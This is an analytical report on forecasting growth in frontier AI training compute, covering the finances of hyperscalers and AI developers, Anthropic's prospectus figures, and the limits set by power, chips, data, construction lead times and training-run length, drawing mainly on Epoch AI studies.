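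Signed contracts bind both parties, but their totals can mislead because the payments may be spread over many years. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in November 2026, shows $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. The commitments run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Spread evenly over 19 years, they come to about $47 billion a year, while Anthropic was already spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter. The payments are unlikely to be even, so a forecaster needs their schedule to know how much growth they imply.

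Capex guidance, in which a company tells shareholders what it expects to spend, is weaker still because the company can revise it every quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the 2026 guidance of the four largest spenders from their earnings reports, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
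| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft made its October cut because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut is not evidence of weaker demand. The January total includes an estimate for Microsoft, so part of the rise by July may come from an error in that estimate rather than a change of plan.

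By October, the 2026 figure was fairly likely to hold because the four companies had already spent over $515 billion. Fitzgerald also notes that their third-quarter spending of $210 billion was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. To reach $730 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow 1.7 times a year from 2024, in line with the earlier trend.

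The companies have only hinted at their 2027 spending, as with Amazon's "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. That would be growth of only 37%, well below the trend. At current price-performance gains, new computing capacity would then about double instead of growing 2.5-fold. A Bank of America estimate, reported in LaC News24's Italian article *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, puts hyperscaler spending at up to $1,163 billion, which is still below the $1,240 billion that another year of 70% growth would require.

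Announced plans deserve the least weight until somebody finances them. The $34.5 billion TPU purchase was the first transaction on a platform that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone say should support more than 20 GW by 2028. A forecaster could reasonably count the first gigawatt and heavily discount the rest. But plans can be financed quickly. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the buildout.

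Adding cloud companies' capex to AI developers' spending commitments can count the same chips twice. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on up to 5 GW of computing from Amazon. Amazon buys chips with its own capex and recovers the cost from customers such as Anthropic, so a total that includes both Amazon's capex and Anthropic's commitment is too high. Amazon is also investing $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, and some of that money may return to Amazon as payment for computing.

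Capex totals can also miss chips and buildings. Anthropic's new TPU systems and several of its data centres belong to separate companies set up to own them, so they don't appear in the four companies' capex. Meta will lease two data centre projects with an expected cost of $41 billion, but owns only 20% of them. On the other hand, over a third of Amazon's third-quarter capex went to businesses other than its cloud division, AWS. The safest approach is to count each chip once, under its owner, and to use contracts only to work out who will use it.

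### Can revenue pay for the next cluster?

Developers and cloud companies will keep buying larger clusters only if the income from them, or the income investors expect, justifies the cost. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, applies this test to the compute trend. If the trend continues, the hardware for the largest training runs will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The largest developers' revenue had been growing by a factor of 2 to 3 each year, and at that rate it would also reach hundreds of billions by then. Developers would then have evidence that each cluster had paid off before buying the next.

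The report also argues from Nvidia's share price. To justify that price, Nvidia would have to increase its annual revenue to about $200 billion, and its customers would have to earn more than that from AI services. The share price is evidence of what investors expect, though they may be wrong. It also isn't independent of the capex figures, because Nvidia's revenue is its customers' capex.

So far, revenue has grown faster than the report assumed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total is approximate. Anthropic's share, $65 billion, comes from a press report based on an unnamed source, and OpenAI's, over $40 billion, does not come from published accounts. The companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently,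 with Anthropic booking the full price and OpenAI only its cut.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better source, although quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The last figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which makes the press report of $65 billion at the end of July credible. Revenue multiplied by 2.4 in the second quarter and by 1.5 in the third, and even the slower rate would compound to more than 4 times a year.

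Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost it much more than long-term ones. Its net loss was far larger, at $23 billion, but is weak evidence of whether AI is profitable, since Financial Express reports that most of the year's net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financial liabilities.

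The companies that buy the chips appear to be in a weaker financial position. Based on figures in IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*, the combined revenue of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud businesses was about $110 billion in the third quarter, up 56% in a year. Capex at those three companies and Meta rose 84%. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell 70% to $62 billion over twelve months. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow in the quarter and raised $28.7 billion by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*.

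Revenue from AI must cover the falling value of the equipment and buildings companies buy, as well as electricity, staff and a return to investors. Suppose AI capex is $1 trillion in one year and is split like Google's, with 65% spent on servers that last six years and 35% on data centres that last 20. Those purchases lose about $126 billion of value a year at first. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. That could perhaps support one such year of capex, but several in a row would need much more revenue. Some of the capex serves advertising and ordinary cloud computing, which have their own revenue, so the shortfall would be smaller than this rough calculation suggests.

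Expected income therefore has to make up the difference, and lenders have been willing to rely on it. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for TPU systems if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is convincing for deals of this size, but the planned 20 GW would cost around $900 billion at the same prices for systems and buildings, and it is much less clear that suppliers could guarantee that much debt.

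### When the leading developers run out of headroom

Even if money is available, leading developers can't outgrow the world's supply of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute. If their capacity grows 4 times a year while the world's grows 3 times, their share rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

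Their share of the world's stock reaches 41% after 2.5 years and 84% after five. Soon afterwards they would be using all of it, and could grow only as fast as the stock does.

More recent data broadly support the starting share. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and OpenAI used 1.7 million. Their combined 2.9 million was 18% of the world's running chips if chips take one quarter to go into operation, or 24% if they take two. The estimates for each company could be off by 25% or more.

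Fourfold annual growth also looks reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Epoch AI reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Capacity could grow faster than spending if chips deliver more computing power per dollar. But the price of renting a given chip rose about 30% in early 2026, which would cancel much of that gain for a developer renting at current prices.

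The world's growth rate now looks too high. The stock tripled in 2025, but chip sales are growing only 2.5 times a year, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, which is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, approaching 2.5 times after that. The two developers would then use up their headroom about two years sooner:

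| End of year | Share if the world's stock triples each year | Share if chip sales grow 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 74% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | |

In the second case, the two developers' growth would have to slow by mid-2029. It would probably slow earlier, since Google, Meta and others also want chips, and much of the supply is already committed under long-term contracts. The two developers can sometimes get around this by paying to use other companies' chips. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

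Once the headroom is gone, training compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's production of computing capacity grew that fast. With price-performance improving 49% a year, capex would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI starts from capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Capex would then reach $2.7 trillion after one year, $7 trillion after two and $19 trillion after three, nearly a fifth of today's world output.

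The illustration's assumptions about the years before that point are also optimistic. Tripling the world's stock every year would soon require capex to double every year. Even the current growth of 70% a year would take capex from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $5 trillion in 2030. If capex growth slows, the world's stock grows more slowly and the two developers reach the limit sooner.

Computing capacity would keep growing even if capex had no room left to rise. If capex followed the trend until 2027 and then stayed flat, better chips would still increase sales of computing capacity by 49% a year, and the total stock would grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2028 and 1.7 in 2029.

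### Is the fast path affordable?

The case for the fast path is that AI revenue has been growing faster than the spending it has to justify. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue triples every year from $105 billion, while the four large companies' capex grows 70% a year from $730 billion, revenue will match capex in about three and a half years. Anthropic already takes in more than it spends on computing, $17 billion against about $10 billion in the third quarter. Demand may also keep growing without better models. You and Bye argue that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its capabilities then stop improving.

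On this view, companies could pay for AI out of what they now spend on wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so developers could afford the next cluster before AI speeds up the whole economy. If investors came to expect AI to automate most work, they might spend far more than the trend implies. Epoch AI cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the optimal level of investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output.

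The opposing argument is that revenue could not keep growing this fast without an economic transformation. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would equal the current world economy in about six years. If revenue only doubles each year, it takes about 12 years to catch up with capex growing at 70%, instead of three and a half. Revenue that grows faster than compute requires customers to pay more per unit of compute, which they will do only while the models become more useful to them. Replacing wages can provide a few trillion dollars, but spending $19 trillion a year would leave too little for everything else unless output had already risen a great deal. Investors would have to pay for the clusters before the clusters could produce that growth, so earlier AI systems would have to speed up the economy first.

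Anthropic's slower third quarter leaves open whether its exponential growth will continue or demand for its products is nearing saturation. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* considers both possibilities. If demand is nearing saturation, Anthropic could struggle to meet commitments that need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions.

The two cases mostly concern different years. Existing contracts, guidance and loans make fast growth credible until about 2028, and Epoch AI also finds that spending plans support the trend until then. After 2028, a forecaster should expect the leading developers' capacity to grow 4 times a year only in a scenario where AI has clearly raised economic growth. Otherwise, their growth should be expected to slow to the world's rate, which is at most 2.5 times a year if capex growth does not accelerate. The largest training run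 could keep growing faster for somewhat longer, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity.

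## How do chips, power, construction time and run length limit growth?

Even a developer with unlimited money can use only the chips that factories have made and the electricity that reaches its sites. Forecasters use the bottleneck method to turn such limits into an upper limit on training compute. They estimate how much of each resource one developer could devote to a single run by a given year, convert each amount into FLOP, and take the smallest result.

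Epoch AI published the founding analysis of this kind, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, in August 2024. Its researchers asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4 times a year, which would take the largest run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. They assumed runs of two to nine months and examined power, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays in computing each step of a run).

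| Constraint | What one run could get by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | steps that fit into the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

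They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible, and that power would limit growth first, followed by chips.

A run needs all of these resources at once, so comparing only the central estimates would be too optimistic. Suppose a run has a 70% chance of getting enough power and the same chance of getting enough chips. If the two are independent, it has only a 49% chance of getting both. If the same investment boom brings both, the chance is closer to 70%. The researchers therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation with correlated inputs. For example, fast growth in data-centre power usually came with fast growth in chip production, and slow progress in chip efficiency usually came with longer runs.

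The ceilings for power and chips also depend on how much of the total supply one run can use. The researchers estimated that Google, the best-supplied company, held about a third of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. They assumed that such a company could put 80% of its computing into one run, because training compute grows so fast that serving last year's model takes little computing by comparison. One run could then use 26% of the total supply, with a range of 16 to 40%.

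This is the most questionable step in the analysis. Epoch AI later estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, a tenth of the share assumed here. With that lower share, the central chip ceiling would fall from 9 × 10^29 to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires. The higher share is feasible if a developer concentrates its chips on one run, but it would then have to give up most of its experiments. Dean (2025), in the *Compute Forecast* for the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the leading company to use only about 20% of its computing for training runs in 2027.

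### Power

To estimate how much power the trend required, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with a power capacity of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Power would then have to grow by a factor of 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200, to roughly 6 GW. (EPRI's later range of 4 to 16 GW assumes that runs lengthen less.)

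They estimated the supply by working down from the national total:

- American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030.
- Data centres that don't run AI would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI.
- A single run could use 26% of that, or about 8 GW, if the developer spread it over several sites.

Spreading a run over several sites requires fast connections, because the sites must combine their results after each batch of training data. A signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel round a fibre loop connecting the main American sites, which is short enough for very large runs. Network capacity matters more, since a single 2024 switch would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but developers can install many switches in parallel for a small fraction of what the chips cost.

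The weakest part of the power estimate is the 15% growth rate. It comes from utilities' and analysts' forecasts of how much power data centres would use, rather than the most that anyone could supply. The researchers acknowledged this and called their estimate conservative. They also calculated that building gas plants to power every new chip would add only about 20% to hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030, so a developer willing to plan three to five years ahead could get much more power.

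Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Running for nine months at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

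They then compared each requirement with the likely supply. Two million chips would be between 1 and 27% of the world's production in 2030. The $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for buildings, looked compatible with announcements such as OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on Stargate over four years. They doubted only that enough power would be available. A 2 GW system in 2028 seemed feasible to them, but 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site used anything close to that. They expected developers to respond by training across several sites. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing, so adding a few missing systems could change the trends, though 9 GW would probably still be exceptional.

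Since then, single sites have grown slightly faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which add about 20% at a company like Amazon. New Carlisle therefore needs roughly 1.2 GW in all, which puts it several months ahead of the projected trend. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

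The 2024 estimate of 30 GW for all AI in the US now looks too low. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. The US has about three-quarters of the computing in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, so US AI was probably already drawing a large part of the 30 GW more than three years before the estimate's target date.

Power equipment has become harder to get. In 2024, Epoch AI expected transformers to take up to two years to arrive and gas plants to take less than two years to build. Large transformers now take two to four years to arrive, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. The backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. If so, a developer that orders a turbine today can't count on having it by 2030, which makes building its own gas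 plants a much weaker option than it seemed in 2024.

### How long does a gigawatt take?

Despite these shortages, companies have built very large sites quickly. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less to build. Build times range from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

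Epoch AI measures construction times from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to when the whole site can draw 1 GW. For sites still under construction, the end date is a projection. If there is no direct evidence of when a building started operating, Epoch AI assumes it did so 150 days after the roof was finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment wasn't there yet.

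This measure leaves out the time a company spends finding land, negotiating for power and ordering equipment. Electrical Contractor reports that the wait for power alone was 12 to 18 months in 2022 and is now four years or more. Both figures can be right, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and companies seldom start building without some plan for power. Its data therefore mostly describe projects that had already solved the hardest problem, getting power.

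A forecaster should therefore assume a two-year lead time for sites where work has begun and a longer one for sites that have only been announced. Because a site can be finished two years after work begins, today's construction is a limited guide to what will exist in 2030. No site that Epoch AI tracks is planned to reach 9 GW, but a developer that had already arranged the power could start building in 2028 and still finish by 2030.

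### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip contains logic, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the logic fast enough to keep it running. Factories make the logic on silicon wafers and then join it to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

In 2024, Epoch AI judged that packaging and memory would limit AI chip production, but that wafers would not. The 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of one generation of production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Memory makers had almost sold out until 2026. TSMC's packaging capacity was also scarce, although the company was more than doubling it that year and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. From these plans, Epoch AI projected that AI chip production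 would grow by 30 to 100% a year.

Dean used the same constraints to forecast the world's total computing capacity. He expected it to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The rate is the product of two others:

1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.25

Chip efficiency means computing speed per unit of chip area, and its historical growth rate is 1.35. For production, Dean expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. In their account of this forecast, discussed earlier, Kumar and Manning swap the efficiency and production growth rates. The product is the same, but the distinction matters here because packaging and memory limit production and don't directly affect efficiency.

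Dean expected this growth to slow after 2027. By then, AI chips would use so much of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity that production could grow only about 1.25 times a year. With the same gains in efficiency, overall growth would be 1.7 times a year. If the leading developers had already taken a large share of the world's chips, their training runs could not grow much faster than this for long.

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026). AI companies can therefore get little more packaging or memory by outbidding other industries, and depend on new plants that take years to build.

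Wafer supply leaves more room for growth. If AI's share of advanced logic starts at 12% in 2025, AI chip production grows by a factor of 1.65 a year and wafer capacity grows 15% a year (the rate Dean assumes), AI's share would reach about 25% in 2027 and 50% in 2029. AI chip designers would have to take capacity from phone and computer makers, and could probably afford to. Apple took around 90% of the capacity of TSMC's newest production lines in 2023, so there is precedent for one customer dominating them. AI's share could rise faster than this because AI chip designers are moving to newer production lines, which have less total capacity.

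So far, supply has grown at least as fast as Dean expected. He forecast 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. Measured in computing power, sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year. This is within the 1.9- to 2.9-fold range implied by the 2024 analysis, which combined 30 to 100% more chips a year with the assumption that each new chip would be 1.44 times as fast as the previous year's.

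More money could increase chip production, but not quickly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for TSMC's last three years of capital spending. But a chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI. A factory approved at the end of 2026 would therefore start producing between late 2029 and late 2031, too late to make most of the chips for a 2030 training run.

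### Data and latency

For data, Epoch AI relied on a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found that a model makes the best use of its compute when it trains on about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter and token. With D tokens of data, the largest efficient run is then:

C = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

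The indexed web contains roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Staying on trend would take a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which needs about 800 trillion tokens, so text alone would not be enough. The researchers thought that images and video could fill the gap, since each would add roughly as much usable data as text does. They were very unsure how many text tokens an image is worth, and their estimates ran from 2 to 290. Because compute depends on the square of the data, this uncertainty helps widen the final compute range to more than three orders of magnitude.

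They left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. They estimated that generating enough of it might double the compute a run needs. Developers have since moved more of their training to reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't describe and which is less directly limited by the amount of human text on the web. The data constraint therefore looks weaker than in 2024, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

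Latency limits how quickly a training run can process its data. A model processes data in batches and must finish one batch before starting the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and each layer takes at least 110 microseconds on 2024 hardware, however many chips the developer adds. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the minimum time rises with the size of the run. Larger batches reduce the number of batches needed, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch adds little to what the model learns.

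The resulting ceiling, 3 × 10^30 FLOP at the low end, is 6,000 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. But the calculation covers training on existing text, where a model can process a whole passage in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each attempt one token at a time, which makes each step take much longer, so the ceiling for these runs may be considerably lower.

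### Does growth slow as projects get bigger?

The bottleneck method estimates what is feasible by a fixed date but gives little information about how fast developers can reach that level. Epoch AI argued in a newsletter essay that growth will slow because larger projects have longer lead times.

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
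| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Longer lead times would delay growth but not slow it if investors committed all the money at once. The essay argues that they won't, because the returns are too uncertain. They are more likely to pay for a moderate expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next one. Each round of investment then takes longer than the last, which slows growth.

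OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and its stock of computing was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the essay puts the date at around 2035. A simple calculation gives nearly the same date if each round of growth multiplies the stock by 2.2, the first round takes one year, and every tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to the length of a round. The first five rounds then take 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years, and the stock passes a trillion dollars during the sixth, in late 2034. If each tenfold increase added only four months, the stock would pass a trillion dollars in early 2032.

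The argument applies mostly to a developer's total stock of computing, because the compute in a single run can grow faster than the stock by taking a larger share of it. For example, if the largest run starts at 15% of the stock, and each year the stock grows by a factor of 2.2 and the run by a factor of 5, the run's share rises to 34% after one year and 77% after two. A third year at those rates would take it past 100%. This fits the essay's estimate that training compute could keep growing at its old rate for one or two years after growth in the stock slows.

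The early slowdown that the essay predicted has mostly not happened. OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year in late 2026, faster than the essay's 2.2-fold rate. The essay projected that Meta's Hyperion site would be complete in late 2029 or 2030, with a lead time of four to five years, but Epoch AI now expects it to be complete in 2028. Developers have also not waited for each round of spending to pay off before committing to more. Anthropic, for example, has signed commitments that run until 2045.

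The essay lists ways to shorten lead times, such as applying for permits before securing funding, and xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. But no developer has yet needed several new chip factories of its own, which have the longest lead times in the table, so the argument is more convincing for growth after about 2028 than for the next two years. A forecaster could reasonably use it to give less weight to scenarios in which total capacity keeps growing at its present rate into the 2030s.

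### Why not train for longer?

A developer short of chips or power could keep increasing training compute by running the same cluster for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If this continued, the largest runs of 2030 might last 16 months, according to Pilz and colleagues.

A very long training run can produce a worse model than a shorter one that starts later. For example, two developers with the same budget might plan to release a model on the same day. One starts early and trains for two years, while the other waits, buys better chips, adopts better algorithms and trains for nine months. If chips and algorithms improve fast enough, the second developer ends up with the better model.

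If the benefit of waiting grows exponentially at rate g, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date is worth:

value ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The value is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, so a developer needs a third as much compute for the same result, and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35 times a year. Together, these gains multiply to 4.05 times a year, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, whose efficiency could grow 2 to 6 times a year.

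The limit is soft. In this formula, a 12-month run is worth only 6% less than the best possible run, and a 16-month run is worth 21% less. A developer that can't get more chips might accept such a loss, but it gains nothing from the extra months compared with starting later, so it has no reason to plan a long run. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which makes a long run less wasteful than the formula implies.

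On the current trend, training runs will reach their maximum length around May 2027, though it could happen anytime between August 2025 and September 2029. Unless developers then add chips faster, annual growth in compute would slow from 5 times to 3.6 times, or from 4.2 times to 3 times, depending on the current rate. By mid-2030, the largest run would use about 2.7 times less compute than the old trend implies.

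The record for a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year, which is too slow to make up the whole difference. A developer could also devote more of each site to one run or train across several sites. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company-owned systems between 2019 and 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, so there was ample capacity for larger runs. Using it would leave less computing for experiments and users.

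### What a feasibility result proves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from research of this kind that developers could train a model with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, ten times more than current growth requires. It adds that chip production is unlikely to prevent growth at current rates until then, "if investment is sustained". That condition is important because a feasibility estimate assumes the investment decisions that forecasters have to predict.

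A feasibility result removes one reason for dropping a scenario. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, forecasters can't reject a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 on the ground that there could not be enough chips or power. Epoch AI did not analyze whether any developer would choose to pay for such a run. Its analysis also covers only the constraints it examined, and an overlooked constraint could turn out to be the tightest.

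The middle of a forecast can also be feasible when its upper end is not. The safety report estimates that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030 and that power suppliers will be able to support runs of about 10 GW. It concludes that energy is unlikely to prevent growth before the end of the decade. But the forecast behind the 4 to 16 GW range has a median of about 9.5 GW, so almost half of its probability lies above 10 GW. The conclusion is reasonable for growth near or below the median, but a 16 GW run would need a separate argument.

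A scenario that exceeds a ceiling isn't necessarily infeasible, because some ceilings are much firmer than others. A forecaster can drop a scenario for 2028 that needs more chip packaging and memory than existing plants and those under construction can supply, since no decision made now would provide the rest in time. The 2024 power ceiling depended on how much demand utilities expected from their customers at the time, so exceeding it is at most a reason to give a scenario less weight.

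## How is a scenario checked against total resources and revised?

A training run can be feasible on its own and still belong to an infeasible scenario, because developers train many models in the same year and also need chips to run experiments and serve users. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI's researchers drafted three growth paths, added up the resources each would need, and lowered the two totals they judged too high. They give both the draft and final figures, so readers can follow the revision.

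The researchers were asking the same question as Kumar and Manning: how many notable models will exceed thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP? Their model has six inputs:

- investment in the largest training run, meaning the purchase price of its chips, servers and network
- hardware price-performance, which grows about 1.3 times a year
- the length of the largest run, which starts at 100 days and grows about 13% a year
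- the number of notable models released each year
- the number of models near the frontier, meaning those with more than 10% of the largest run's compute
- the distribution of compute across models, taken from 2010 to 2024

Multiplying the first three inputs gives the compute of the largest run. The other inputs determine the number and size of the smaller runs. The model then draws a random set of runs for each year and counts those above a threshold.

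Only investment and the two model counts differ between the scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, investment then levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the median scenario, past trends continue until 2030. The argument is that revenue has been growing about as fast as investment, roughly threefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, investors believe that AI will soon automate much of the economy and expect trillions of dollars in revenue. Developers also get around bureaucratic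 obstacles and build faster than expected.

### From training runs to gigawatts

The scenarios specify investment only for the largest run, so the researchers had to work out what all the runs together would require. They did this in four steps:

1. Add up the training compute of every notable model projected for a year. In the median scenario, the total is about five times the compute of the largest run.
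2. Divide by the number of seconds in a year and by the speed that the best available chip achieves. This gives the number of chips that would have to run all year.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the power and the price of each.
4. Compare the totals with independent estimates of what the world could supply.

For the comparison, they used a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI data centres had 11 GW of capacity worldwide in 2024, and a projection of about 100 GW by 2030. They also consulted a report by RAND, an American research institute.

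The near-term totals looked feasible because training needed about 1 GW in 2026 in the median scenario and 5 GW in the aggressive one, both less than the capacity that already existed. The 2030 totals looked too high, so the researchers cut investment in the largest run from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. They left the conservative scenario unchanged.

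The revised scenarios still need about 50 GW and 700 GW for training. The drafts would have needed about 75 GW and 1,400 GW, because the model sets the size of every run relative to the largest, so power rises in proportion to investment. In the first scenario, the revision cuts training's share of the projected 100 GW from three-quarters to half, a share Epoch AI considers feasible.

That judgement depends on training's share of AI computing, which EPRI describes as unclear. In figures Google published in 2022, training took 40% of the energy used for machine learning. If training also got 40% of the 100 GW, the median scenario would need a quarter more power than its allowance, and the same check would cut investment again, to about $160 billion. The calculation also assumes that every chip is the latest model and never sits idle, so real training fleets would need more power than calculated.

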